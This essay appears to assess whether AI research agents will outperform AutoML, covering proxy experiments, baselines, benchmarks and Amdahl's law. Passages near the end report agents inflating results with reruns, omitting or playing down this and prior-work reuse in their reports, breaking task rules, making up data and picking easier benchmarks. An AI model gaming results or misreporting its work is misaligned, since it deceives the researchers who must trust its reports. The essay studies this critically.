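There seems to be room to improve proxies, because people have recently found much better ones. Companies often compare datasets by training small models on them, all with the same settings. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) showed that a slight change in the learning rate can reverse the result. It compared two versions of a web dataset, one with duplicates removed more strictly. The looser version did better at one learning rate, and the stricter version did better at a slightly higher one.

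To fix this, they trained the small models with a learning rate far too low for normal use. At such a low rate, the change in a model's error depends almost entirely on whether the data moves the weights in a useful direction. At higher rates, it also depends on the curvature of the error, which can reverse the ranking of two datasets. Across 23 datasets, the rank correlation between results from the small models and from carefully tuned models about eight times larger rose above 0.95.

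Changing the measurement can also help. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) notes that very small models often do no better than chance on benchmarks. Counting their right answers therefore reveals little. Magnusson and colleagues instead used the probabilities the models gave to the answers. On several benchmarks, this picked the better dataset more than 80% of the time, using 0.01% of the compute needed to train the larger model.

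Agents are getting good at the kind of work needed to find such tricks, since anyone can score a proxy by comparing its rankings with those of larger models already trained. Unlike the 2016 controller, an agent can also question its own test. It can notice that a result depends on the learning rate, add a second model size or read the literature on proxies. But it can act on this only if people let it change the test, and in autoresearch they did not.

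Results that agents found in small experiments have not always held at larger sizes. Those from autoresearch and from Chen and colleagues' agents carried over to larger models, but Anthropic's result on supervising a stronger model did not carry over cleanly.

Agents, like AutoML, depend on small experiments as proxies for large ones. Human researchers do too, and the field still moved quickly, so this dependence is unlikely to be the main reason AutoML changed so little and is only a weak reason to expect agents to disappoint. It matters more for forecasts of very fast progress, because agents could do every part of a researcher's job and still have to wait for the same large experiments.

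## Whether reported gains survive strong baselines

The apparent size of a gain also depends on the baseline. Suppose a search finds a network one percentage point better than the best hand-designed one, but a network drawn at random from the same search space is 0.9 points better. The search then accounts for only a tenth of the gain. In 2019 and 2020, several groups re-examined architecture search with stronger baselines, and much of its apparent advantage disappeared. Researchers have begun to run similar tests on agents.

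### Architecture search against chance

Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, gave random search about as much compute as the leading methods used. On Penn Treebank, the original ENAS paper had compared its method with only one random architecture, and the original paper on DARTS, another method that shares weights among candidates, had used only eight. Li and Talwalkar's random search tried more than 300 architectures in two GPU-days by stopping weak candidates early. It trained each architecture for one pass over the data, trained the best quarter for four times as long, and repeated this selection up to a maximum of 300 passes.

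The best architecture from the first version of random search reached a perplexity of 56.4, compared with published results of 56.3 for ENAS and 55.7 for DARTS. A second version, which used shared weights to score 2,000 random architectures at a time, reached 55.5, better than any earlier design found by architecture search on that test.

Li and Talwalkar then repeated their experiment with new seeds. A seed is the number that determines a program's random choices, so changing it shows how much a result depends on luck. The perplexity rose one point, to 56.5, which was more than the gap between ENAS and DARTS. They also checked 12 recent papers that introduced new search methods at leading conferences, and found that none supplied everything needed to reproduce its results exactly.

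Yu, Sciuto and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search*, used an even simpler baseline, a single architecture chosen at random. They ran each method with ten seeds. On CIFAR-10, ENAS, DARTS and NAO beat the random architectures by less than half a percentage point on average. On Penn Treebank, the random architectures had an average perplexity of 60.1 (lower is better), compared with 59.9 for ENAS, 60.6 for DARTS and 62.0 for NAO.

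Weight sharing was part of the reason. Yu and colleagues built a space of only 32 language-model designs so they could train each one separately. The ranking from shared weights had almost no correlation with the ranking from separate training. When they trained the search methods on image networks without weight sharing, the methods beat random selection by a significant margin. So guided search could work, but weight sharing, which made it practical by reducing computation, had largely removed its advantage.

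Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, compared eight search methods with random sampling on five image datasets. For each pairing of method and dataset, they trained eight architectures found by the search and eight random ones in the same way. In 13 of the 40 pairings, the architectures found by the search were worse on average.

They then kept the architectures random and changed only the training. Tricks such as hiding part of each image and training for longer raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 by more than three percentage points, while the largest gain from any search method was 0.69 points. With all the tricks, the best of eight random architectures came within 0.25 points of the best published result. When a paper introduces both a new search method and a better training procedure, gains from the training could therefore easily be credited to the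 search.

*Can weight sharing outperform random architecture search?* (2020) tested larger and harder search spaces, where a random architecture is less likely to be good, and found substantial gains over random search on some realistic tasks. The 2019 results therefore partly reflect search spaces that people had filled with good designs, as NASNet's designers had.

Lindauer and Hutter (2019), in *Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search*, turned such criticisms into a checklist of 14 practices. They asked researchers to compare new methods with both random sampling and random search, count all the compute a method uses, and repeat each experiment with different seeds. They chose not to name papers that fell short, and suggested that readers open five recent papers at random instead.

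### How luck picks winners

Repeated runs matter most when researchers keep only the best result. Suppose a researcher tries 20 changes to a training program and none of them has an effect. The scores will still differ, because each run starts from different random weights. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of the 20 will on average be about 1.9 standard deviations better than the mean. With a standard deviation of 0.001, that is an apparent gain of 0.0019. If the researcher reruns the winner with a new seed, the expected gain is zero. Running every change four times and averaging before choosing would halve the false gain but take four times the compute.

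A loop like autoresearch compares each change with the best score so far. If *i* runs are equally good, the last one has a 1 in *i* chance of being the best. Counting the original program as the first run, 700 useless changes would produce on average

$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{3}+\dots+\frac{1}{701}\approx 6$$

false improvements. Karpathy's agent found about 20 in roughly 700 attempts. Many of its changes presumably made the program worse, which leaves less room for false improvements, so luck probably explains only a few of the 20.

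The changes also sped up a larger model, which is better evidence that most of the gain was real, because gains that came from lucky scores would not have carried over. According to gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026), the larger model had 24 layers, twice as many as the one the agent had worked on.

### Agents against classical tuners

*Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, March 2026) is the closest modern counterpart to the 2019 studies. It compares nine methods on the autoresearch task. Hutter, who co-wrote the checklist, is a co-author, so people who develop classical tuning methods were testing methods that compete with their own.

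Each method had 24 hours of training time on one GPU and ran with three seeds. As in Karpathy's version, each trial trained a model of about 50 million weights for five minutes. The score was bits per byte, the average number of bits the model would need to encode each byte of new text, so lower is better. Karpathy's original settings scored about 0.991.

To define a search space, the team wrote a program that collected 14 settings from Karpathy's training script, including the number of layers, the batch size and several learning rates. People chose only the allowed ranges. These were the methods:

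- **Random search** draws all 14 settings at random.
- **TPE** divides past trials into good and bad ones and estimates how likely a configuration *x* is in each group. It then looks for a high ratio $\ell(x)/g(x)$, where $\ell$ is the estimate for the good group and *g* the one for the bad group.
- **CMA-ES** draws candidates from a bell-shaped cloud and keeps moving and reshaping the cloud toward the ones that did well.
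- **SMAC** predicts scores with a large set of decision trees.
- **LLAMBO**, in two versions, asks a language model to predict the scores.
- **Two agents** read the history of past trials. One proposes values for the 14 settings, and the other rewrites the training code.
- **Centaur**, the team's own hybrid, runs CMA-ES but hands 30% of the trials to a language model, which sees the current state of CMA-ES and may replace its proposal.

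Most of the language-model methods used Qwen3.5-27B, a mid-sized open model. The team also tried stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.6, in the code-writing agent and in Centaur.

| Method | Average best score | Standard deviation between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Centaur with Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 | 0.0012 |
| Centaur with Qwen | 0.9763 | 0.0005 |
| TPE | 0.9768 | 0.0019 |
| Code-writing agent with Opus 4.6 | 0.9770 | 0.0027 |
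| SMAC | 0.9778 | 0.0020 |
| CMA-ES | 0.9785 | 0.0036 |
| Code-writing agent with Qwen | 0.9814 | 0.0046 |
| LLAMBO, original version | 0.9862 | 0.0041 |
| Random search | 0.9873 | 0.0021 |
| LLAMBO, later version | 0.9882 | 0.0012 |
| Agent limited to 14 settings, with Qwen | 0.9904 | 0.0002 |

TPE and the agent with Opus 4.6 differ by 0.0002, about a tenth of the standard deviation between seeds, so the test doesn't show which is better. Both beat random search by about 0.010, far too much to be luck.

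That result differs from the 2019 results, in which random search nearly matched the methods people were excited about. Here random search achieved only about a quarter of TPE's improvement over the original settings. More than half of its trials ran out of memory, but these failed within 30 seconds, so it still completed about 250 full trials to TPE's 280. A good agent beat random search, a test that much of architecture search had failed, but it did no better than TPE, a tuning method from 2011.

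Centaur's lead over TPE is less certain. The gap is 0.0029, and with three runs on each side the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.0019^2+0.0012^2}{3}}\approx 0.0013$$

so the gap is a little over two standard errors. With so few runs, that is suggestive but not conclusive.

It is also unclear how much the strong model contributed. In a separate test with two seeds, Centaur scored 0.9744 with a 0.8-billion-parameter Qwen model controlling 10% of the trials, almost as good as the version with Opus 4.6. That score was the best from the five shares of trials the team tried with the small model, so it is probably somewhat lucky. When either Qwen model controlled 80% of the trials, Centaur did worse than CMA-ES alone.

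In one run, the language model improved a CMA-ES proposal by using knowledge that CMA-ES lacks. CMA-ES had proposed a batch size of 61 and an attention pattern in which every layer looks far back in the text. The language model changed the batch size to 64, which suits the hardware better, and chose short-range attention, which needs less memory. These changes produced a new best score for the run. But across the whole run, the language model had 32% of the trials and produced 25% of the improvements, so its trials were no more productive than the others.

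Ferreira and colleagues did not count the language models' inference time, which favored those models in the comparison. Other choices disadvantaged them. The agents had no tools for looking up papers or documentation, and the Qwen models ran with their reasoning mode off. The study also covers only one task, and the researchers did not check whether the winning settings worked on a larger model.

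### Newer models on similar tasks

Opus 4.6 is several generations old. Reruns in May 2026 added seeds and two newer models, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6. Two agents then averaged slightly better than TPE, but the difference was well within the noise. The newer models did not clearly improve on Opus 4.6. Going from three seeds to eight moved TPE's own average by about 0.0004, twice the original gap between TPE and the Opus agent.

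In *Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch*, Brunzema, Tiao and colleagues (2026) used Opus 4.8 and ten seeds to compare Centaur, LLAMBO and their own agent, Sara, with Ax, a well-tuned classical optimizer. Sara can consult a classical optimizer, change how that optimizer searches and overrule its suggestions.

On neural-network tuning tasks with a written description, Sara and LLAMBO started strongly but finished very close to Ax. On artificial problems without a description, Sara did about as well as Ax, while LLAMBO and Centaur did much worse and sometimes lost to random sampling. Centaur's good result on autoresearch may therefore depend on the model recognizing the kind of problem it is tuning. Brunzema and colleagues had an interest in Centaur doing badly, just as Ferreira's team had an interest in it doing well.

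Agents do much better when the task rewards changes that aren't in any list of settings. *Auto-Research Arena* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, October 2026) presents a benchmark that uses the autoresearch setup with nine goals, such as making the model smaller or faster to train. A candidate counts only if it scores below 1.05 bits per byte, a threshold slightly worse than the original program's score, and stays within limits on other resources. Each method had 100 experiments per goal.

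The table compares TPE with a simple agent loop that used Claude Opus 5. The loop kept one program, tried one change at a time and adopted any valid improvement.

| Goal (lower is better) | Original program | TPE | Simple agent loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 50.3 million | 26.4 million | 15.2 million |
| Training text needed, in tokens | 399 million | 388 million | 152 million |
| Training time | 600 seconds | 510 seconds | 210 seconds |
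| Peak memory in training | 44.0 GiB | 5.9 GiB | 0.6 GiB |
| Time to generate text | 465 ms | 231 ms | 99 ms |

TPE came last overall among the seven methods the team tested in the Opus 5 group. The comparison is uneven because TPE could change only a fixed list of settings, while the agents could rewrite the code. For example, agents shrank the model by using a single block of layers eight times, with separately learned strengths at each depth, which TPE had no way to propose. But freedom to change the code is a real advantage of agents, and it mattered far more with these goals than it had in March.

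The simple loop also came second overall with both Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, ahead of several more elaborate systems. This fits Gideoni and colleagues' finding that plain sampling often matches evolutionary search. The scaffolding around a language model needs to be tested against a strong baseline as much as the model itself does.

Each candidate was trained with only one seed, so a model could meet the hard limit by luck. In a side experiment, the loop's smallest valid model scored 1.0497, just under the limit of 1.05, and might have failed with another seed. This is a minor concern when a method cuts a model's size by two thirds, but it matters when two agent systems have similar results.

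The results were weaker in longer training runs. Chen, Ge and colleagues took six winning programs from the ten-minute searches and trained them for an hour. Several stayed ahead of the original program for more than 40 minutes, but all six finished behind it, partly because their learning rates had dropped too early for a long run. A new search with hour-long training reused and adapted ideas from the earlier searches. Its best model scored 0.9112, against 0.9295 for the original program at the same size. This is good evidence that the ideas were useful, but it would be stronger if the original program had also been tuned for hour-long runs with a classical tuner.

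*AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) used research code from ten areas, such as training image generators or making a model forget selected information. An agent had four hours to improve the training algorithm. The benchmark then ran the agent's code from scratch for up to 12 hours and compared the result with that of the original code under the same conditions. The agent never had access to the final test.

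The agents made the code worse in 124 of 290 attempts (43%). On a scale where the original algorithm scores 0.1 and a perfect result scores 1, the average was 0.166, and the best system, using Opus 5, averaged 0.250. Attempts that changed how the model learns averaged 0.226, while those that only adjusted things like settings and training length averaged 0.126. The agents made the first kind of change more often when they spent more effort on reasoning.

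A researcher can limit the harm from a 43% failure rate by testing the new code and keeping the old version if it performs better, but that final test takes up to 12 hours of GPU time per attempt. Chi and colleagues also compared the agents with the unmodified original code, so the benchmark doesn't measure how much of the gain four hours of conventional tuning would have achieved.

### The checklist applied to automated research

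Three of Lindauer and Hutter's recommendations are especially useful for judging claims about automated research: strong baselines, equal budgets and repeated runs. A test at larger scale, which their checklist doesn't ask for, is also worth adding because results on proxies may not hold at that scale.

The table applies these four checks to autoresearch, AlphaEvolve, Centaur and ASI-Arch. ASI-Arch is a system of language-model agents that designs architectures. Its developers announced it in July 2025 as an "AlphaGo moment" for the field, referring to the program that beat a world champion at Go. It ran 1,773 experiments over 20,000 GPU-hours to look for better versions of linear attention, which needs less compute than the attention used in most transformers. The team reported 106 designs that improved on the state of the art.

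| System | Baseline | Equal budget | Repeated runs | Larger scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoresearch | Karpathy's own tuned program | No competing search | No | Yes, from 12 layers to 24 |
| AlphaEvolve | Best known results, existing Google code, and AlphaEvolve with parts removed | Only against its own reduced versions | Three seeds, on two problems | Yes, in Google's own systems |
| ASI-Arch | Architectures designed by people | No competing search | One search | Partly, on models that were still small |
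| Centaur | Random search, three classical tuners, and agents | Yes, apart from the model's thinking time | Three seeds | No |

None of the four passes every check, but some gaps are more serious than others. Repeated runs matter little for AlphaEvolve's mathematical results, because anyone can verify that a matrix multiplication method is correct, however lucky the search was. They matter a lot for ASI-Arch, which chose its winners from many noisy training runs, and this makes its count of 106 hard to interpret. If all 1,773 designs had been exactly as good as the baseline, about half would have beaten it by luck in a single comparison.

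Karpathy's results hold up at a larger scale, but his report lacked the baseline needed to show that the task required an agent. Ferreira's team later ran that comparison, and a classical tuner did about as well as an agent. Many other reports have no such follow-up. According to Fortune (2026), Shopify's chief executive, Tobias Lütke, let autoresearch run overnight on one of the company's models and reported a 19% gain after 37 experiments. The gain may be real and valuable, but without a tuner's result from a similar overnight run, nobody can say how much of it required a language model.

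### Gains by human researchers shrink too

Weak baselines also occur in research done by people, which makes them a weaker link between AutoML and agents. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, the 2025 study that found shrinking gains in larger models, mainly tested optimizers that people had designed. Their inventors had claimed that these optimizers trained language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, the standard choice.

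The study carefully tuned ten optimizers, including AdamW, and compared them at four model sizes. Much of the advantage claimed for the new optimizers over AdamW disappeared, partly because earlier researchers had tuned their own optimizer but not AdamW. In one common setup for a small model, choosing a better learning rate alone made AdamW up to twice as fast, as large a gain as any claimed for the new optimizers. The best new optimizers were still somewhat faster after fair tuning.

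AI research advanced quickly in these years even though human researchers also often overstated their gains by using weak baselines. Weak baselines therefore can't explain why AutoML didn't change the field. They do explain why people expected too much of it and were so disappointed when better comparisons arrived. AutoML's modest effect must have another cause, such as narrow search spaces or the small share of research that it automated.

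Forecasters should still discount the gains that agents and their developers report, much as they would a new optimizer's claimed speedup. Agents could make reported gains less reliable, because they can easily try thousands of changes and report the luckiest result. They could also make reported gains more reliable by tuning old methods properly and rerunning everything with five seeds, which is tedious work that people tend to skip but agents can do whenever there is enough compute.

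The comparison with random search is more informative about agents than the general tendency to exaggerate. By 2019, it was hard to show that much of architecture search beat random search. Agents beat random search easily in March 2026, and by October they were well ahead of a classical tuner on goals that rewarded new code. This part of AutoML's record is little reason to lower a forecast for agents, but it is a good reason to ask what any impressive result was compared with.

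## How much of the research job is automated

Even a perfect architecture search would have left most of a researcher's job unchanged. Language-model agents can at least attempt every part of the job, and people who reject the comparison with AutoML often cite this difference. How much it matters depends on how much of the work lies outside architecture search and how well agents do that work.

### Six research tasks

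Toner and colleagues divide AI research into six tasks, following a small earlier study of researchers and engineers. They assign creating hypotheses and designing experiments mainly to scientists, and running experiments and analyzing results mainly to engineers. They assign communication and studying other people's research to both. The table adds a rough judgment of how much of each task AutoML and agents cover.

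| Task | AutoML | Agents in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Creating hypotheses | No | Yes, but the ideas are often naive or borrowed |
| Designing experiments | Only picking the next candidate to test | Yes, and better than experts on some short, measurable problems |
| Running experiments | Yes, for one kind of experiment that people had programmed | Yes, including writing and fixing the code |
| Analyzing results | Only comparing scores | Yes, but with misleading reports |
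| Communication | No | Yes, with the same weakness |
| Studying other work | No | Yes |

Some agent systems are nearly as narrow as AutoML. Autoresearch, as Zhang and colleagues point out, automates only coding and experimentation.

Agents also help more with some tasks than with others. Researchers interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) expected engineering to be easier to automate than coming up with ideas. At the July 2025 workshop that Toner and colleagues describe, engineering was still one of the areas where AI helped most. One participant said that on well-chosen tasks models did in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours. Another had used his company's tools to generate about a thousand environments for training future models, far more than he could have made himself.

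Scientists now also commonly use language models for reading and writing, which AutoML did not address. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) studied 1,819 academic scientists from several fields and found that these two activities accounted for more than half of the average participant's scientific messages to ChatGPT.

The six-task breakdown is coarse and leaves out fundraising, hiring, and buying and managing hardware. Epoch AI has published a finer list of more than sixty tasks at leading AI companies, including rescuing a training run that has gone wrong and maintaining large computing clusters. It gives each task a subjective rating from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. Epoch AI warns that future AI systems might make progress in ways that don't resemble human research, in which case a list of human tasks would leave out what mattered.

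### What a partial speedup is worth

Amdahl's law, which comes from computer design, gives the overall speedup when only part of a job gets faster:

$$\text{overall speedup}=\frac{1}{(1-p)+\frac{p}{s}}$$

Here *p* is the share of the original working time spent on tasks that get faster, and *s* is how many times faster those tasks become. The rest of the work, 1 − *p*, takes as long as before.

Suppose choosing architectures and training settings takes 10% of a researcher's time, and AutoML does it instantly. The researcher then works 1/0.9, or about 1.11, times as fast. Nobody seems to have measured the real share, but if it was near 10%, the effect of even perfect AutoML would have been easy to overlook. That would be consistent with Lambert's memory that AutoML never changed his job.

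If agents do 80% of the work ten times as fast, the overall speedup is 1/(0.2 + 0.08), or about 3.6. The fifth of the work that agents don't do then takes up 71% of the researcher's time, so even infinitely fast agents would raise the speedup only to 5.

The law measures only time, not the quality of the results. An automated search may find a better network than the researcher would have, as the EfficientNet search arguably did, which is useful even if it saves no time. People also change how they work when a task takes less time. A researcher who used to run ten experiments a week may run a hundred instead of finishing early, and how much this speeds up the research depends on how useful the extra ninety are.

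### Adding more agents

In Interconnects, Lambert uses Amdahl's law to argue that huge numbers of agents will add less than people expect. A researcher who moves from writing code by hand to directing three or four agents gains a lot. A small number of people can get more out of 30 or 40, but few could think of 300 or 400 useful tasks for agents every day. So even a company with the equivalent of 10,000 remote workers in a data center will struggle to direct them all at one problem.

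The law was originally about adding processors to a computer, so it fits this case well. Suppose a researcher hands over a fixed share of the work, each agent works as fast as the researcher would, and the agents divide the work perfectly. The overall speedups are then:

| Number of agents | 90% of the work handed over | 99% handed over |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.1 | 3.9 |
| 40 | 8.2 | 28.8 |
| 400 | 9.8 | 80.2 |

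If people still do 10% of the work, going from 40 agents to 400 increases the speedup by only about a fifth. Lambert makes this point and would expect an even smaller gain, because agents built on the same model tend to come up with the same solutions and so repeat much of each other's work.

People may not keep the remaining 10% of the job. Toner and colleagues describe a path on which AI takes over more and more of the activities once reserved for people until it runs the whole process. With 400 agents, work that is 99% automated goes about eight times as fast as work that is 90% automated. The last few percent of the job therefore matter most to a forecast, and they are also the hardest to measure.

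Lambert thinks AI systems that direct other agents will soon have the same problem of finding enough useful work for them. He also expects the intuition of the best few researchers and the time experiments take to remain the final bottleneck. That could be right, but it is a prediction about what agents will be unable to learn. Amdahl's law doesn't support it, because the law only describes what happens if some of the work stays slow.

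With AutoML, the rest of the work was bound to stay slow because a search program, unlike a language model, could not take on new tasks. According to Toner and colleagues, each new generation of language models has taken on tasks that previously needed a person.

### Designing experiments without writing code

The intuition Lambert has in mind includes knowing which experiment to run next and what to conclude from it. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this separately from coding. Each model could describe experiments but not code or run them. For every model, the same coding agent, based on Claude Opus 4.8, implemented the experiments, ran them on a single GPU, and reported the results. The eight problems had fixed goals and covered areas such as choosing pre-training data and fine-tuning models. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of GPU time.

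Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, at least two per problem, who used the same coding agent under the same limits but planned without AI help. The best human attempt on each problem became the standard. A model's "compute multiplier" is the GPU time the expert needed to reach a given score, divided by the GPU time the model needed. If the expert took 40 GPU hours and the model took 20, the multiplier is 2.

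Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37, and its average attempt cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's. The multiplier of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Their final scores relative to the experts' have doubled every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Models' speed at reaching an expert's result has therefore improved much faster than their ability to surpass it.

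This is the best evidence for the reply to Lambert, because a task that looked likely to remain a human specialty came within reach of agents in about a year. It also bears on the argument that compute will limit research, since a researcher who needs fewer experiments can do more research with the same hardware.

But Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems for their quick feedback and easily verified results. They also made that choice themselves rather than leaving it to a model, and models have done much worse at judging which research proposals are worth pursuing.

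### Writing a whole paper

The AI Scientist, which the Tokyo company Sakana AI built with university researchers, was an early attempt to cover every task. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* describes how it works:

1. The system proposes research ideas within a field that a person names, searches the literature and drops ideas that are too close to existing work.
2. It writes code and runs experiments in four stages: a first working version, tuning, the main experiments, and tests that remove parts of the method to see what matters. At each stage it tries several versions and continues from the best.
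3. It takes notes on the results, makes plots and writes a paper, searching for related work in up to 20 rounds.
4. An automated reviewer scores the paper.

The team submitted three of its papers to a workshop at ICLR 2025, with the organizers' permission. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions came from an AI system, but not which ones. One of the three received scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the average needed for acceptance, while the other two fell short. The team withdrew the higher-scoring paper, as planned from the start, but the organizers said it would most likely have been accepted otherwise.

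According to *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025), the successful paper tested whether encouraging a language model's internal representations to change smoothly over time would help it combine familiar elements in new ways. The result was negative, which fit the workshop's focus on ideas that had not worked.

The workshop was fairly easy to get into, accepting 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. If each of the three papers had a 70% chance of passing review, at least two would have passed about 78% of the time. The team's own reviewers agreed that one paper was good enough for the workshop and none for the main conference.

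The team also picked out the most promising results at each stage, though nobody edited the papers. The team argues that without this filtering the same three papers would still have existed, in a larger set that cost more to produce. That is true, but somebody would have had to find them, and deciding which results deserve attention is part of a researcher's job.

The models behind this result are old, and the automated reviewer gave higher scores to papers written with newer ones. Other systems have gone further. Zochi, for example, had a paper accepted at the main ACL 2025 conference, a leading venue for language research. But Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026) note in *The more you automate, the less you see* that people must check Zochi's output at three points before it can continue.

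Luo and colleagues also tested The AI Scientist's second version and a similar system, Agent Laboratory, on an invented problem that the models could not have seen in training. Both systems sometimes made up extra data or used only part of the data provided, without saying so in the paper. When they chose which experiments to report, they favored those that did well on the final test, which makes lucky results look like real ones. When The AI Scientist's second version could see the best existing score on each benchmark, it tended to choose the easier benchmarks.

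These problems are almost impossible to spot in the finished paper. A language model checking for them was right 53.7% of the time when it had only the papers, barely better than guessing, and 81.5% of the time when it also had the code and logs. This matches what Zhang and colleagues found when they checked 117 agent-written papers against the experiments. A system can therefore do all six tasks and still leave people with a lot of checking.

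### Changing how a model learns

A paper can be publishable without improving AI. AI4AI-Bench, the August 2026 benchmark on which agents made the original code worse in 43% of attempts, tests work closer to the kind that drives progress. Chi and colleagues chose ten projects for it, including reinforcement learning, training a model to predict human preferences, and pruning, which removes weights from a trained model.

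While working on the code, an agent could test its ideas on a cheap proxy as often as it liked. Each project has its own measure of success, so Chi and colleagues converted the final results to a common scale. For results better than the original algorithm's, the score is

$$0.1+0.9\times\frac{\text{new result}-\text{original result}}{\text{perfect result}-\text{original result}}$$

If an agent raises accuracy from 40% to 55%, it closes a quarter of the gap to 100% and scores 0.325.

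A perfect score on this scale often requires something no researcher could achieve, such as predicting every word of a text with certainty, so the low average of 0.166 and the best system's 0.250 don't necessarily mean the agents did badly. Chi and colleagues didn't test human experts, so we can't tell from the scores how far agents are from human performance.

Chi and colleagues could classify what the agents changed in 263 submissions. Of these, 141 adjusted only things like training length, settings and model capacity, which is roughly what AutoML already automated. The other 122 changed how the model learns, for example by rewriting the quantity that training minimizes. The share of submissions that made this second kind of change rose from 8% at the lowest level of reasoning effort to 64% at the highest, and the average score rose from 0.094 to 0.196.

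Some of these changes took ingenuity. In one project, which combined 72 trained models into one, an agent first built its own testing tool, which cut the time per test from about 190 seconds to 0.38. It then used the tool to compare five ways of combining the models.

In another project, several agents replaced reinforcement learning on a puzzle with imitation of perfect solutions, and the model solved every puzzle. This was clever, but it would be of little use on problems for which nobody can compute the perfect solution. Even excluding this project, submissions that changed how the model learns did better on average, but stronger systems also made such changes more often, so the changes may not explain the whole difference.

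### Finding a method that people had already found

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) presents early results from Epoch AI's InnovationEval, the hardest test so far, in which agents must make an actual advance. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a post-training method that would beat a strong existing one. Owen and Bye then compared the gains with those of a recently published human method that neither model had seen, and that the agents could not look up because they had no internet access.

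The human method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). A language model learning to code by reinforcement learning usually gets a single number for each attempt, such as 1 if the program works and 0 if it doesn't. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) points out that this number reveals little about which part of the attempt went wrong, while error messages often identify that part. SDPO uses the model as its own teacher to turn these messages into a much more detailed training signal.

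Neither agent found anything comparable. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared results after similar amounts of training time and left out gains that came from breaking the rules, Sol's share fell to 15%. Even that seemed to come from earlier methods Sol had access to. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

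Both agents claimed more than they had achieved. When they stopped making progress, they repeated almost identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate the results, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints." Fable 5's report mentioned its reruns only in passing, and Sol's report didn't mention its own. Both reports also described the new methods at length without making clear that these methods had little effect or came from existing work.

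Misleading reports slow research down because somebody has to check everything. Suppose agents do 95% of a project almost instantly. If people can trust the results, the project goes 20 times as fast. If checking the agents' work takes people 30% as long as doing it themselves, the speedup is 1/(0.05 + 0.285), or about 3.

Owen and Bye also tested two newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra achieved the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, which it didn't mention in its report. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several bad results. Neither matched the original, nor did Fable 5 when Owen and Bye gave it the paper's text. They conclude that carrying out ideas is still a bottleneck, not just having them. This is surprising because researchers in the 2024 interviews had expected engineering to be the easier part to automate.

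One target method can't show how agents would do on research in general. SDPO is also a demanding target, because Owen and Bye chose it after it had succeeded. Most human projects don't produce a method that good. If one in ten does, a typical human team with the same 3,000 GPU-hours would usually fall short too. No human team tried the task under the same conditions, so the 15% doesn't measure the agents' ability as a share of a researcher's.

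The tests with the paper also lack a human attempt for comparison. People often struggle to reproduce published machine-learning results, so nobody knows how much of the agents' trouble came from the task itself.

InnovationEval shows that two of the strongest models of mid-2026 could not produce an advance of this kind when asked, and that their own reports did not indicate whether they had succeeded. Unless agents improve quickly, this is hard to reconcile with Clark's estimate of a 60% chance that research will be done with no people involved by the end of 2028.

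It is easier to reconcile with *TasteVal*. Opus 5.5 is newer than Fable 5 or Sol, and people had not already spent years optimizing solutions to the problems it worked on. METR (2026), an independent organization that tests AI models, warns that agents may find good solutions to textbook problems without being able to improve the highly optimized algorithms at the frontier.

However, agents are improving quickly. Owen and Bye call progress "exceptionally fast" and write that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have. The previous February, a senior researcher at Epoch AI tried to hand his tasks over to AI, and it failed all of them. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that by October, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored an average of 65% on a larger set of the staff's real tasks, including planning research projects. The two sets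 of tasks differ, so these results don't measure a trend.

AutoML automated only a small part of the research job, which is a good explanation for its modest payoff. Agents don't have that limit, so on this point AutoML's record should count for little against them. The work that people can't yet hand over could still hold agents back, and InnovationEval makes clear that this includes checking whether an agent's discovery is real.

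## Whether the bitter lesson favors the forecasts

AutoML's payoff may also have been modest because people built their own ideas about good designs into the search. Methods that rely on such built-in ideas have a poor record in AI. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, generalized from that record in what he called the bitter lesson, which people now cite both for and against forecasts about research agents.

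### What Sutton claimed

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argued that general methods that use computation eventually outperform methods built on human knowledge by a large margin, because computation keeps getting cheaper. The amount available hardly changes during a single research project, so adding human knowledge is one of the few ways to get better results. Over a somewhat longer period, far more computation becomes available, and the methods that can use it do better.

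He names two methods that seem to keep improving no matter how much computation is added: search, which tries many possibilities, and learning. His first case is chess, where the program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. The same thing happened in Go 20 years later, where learning from self-play was also important. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, networks that learn from images replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes.

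Sutton thinks ideas still matter. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he says that AI needs "fancy algorithms", as long as they scale with computation and not with human input. Even in his vision example, he mentions that modern networks still use convolution, which is a human design.

### Why AutoML looked like the next case
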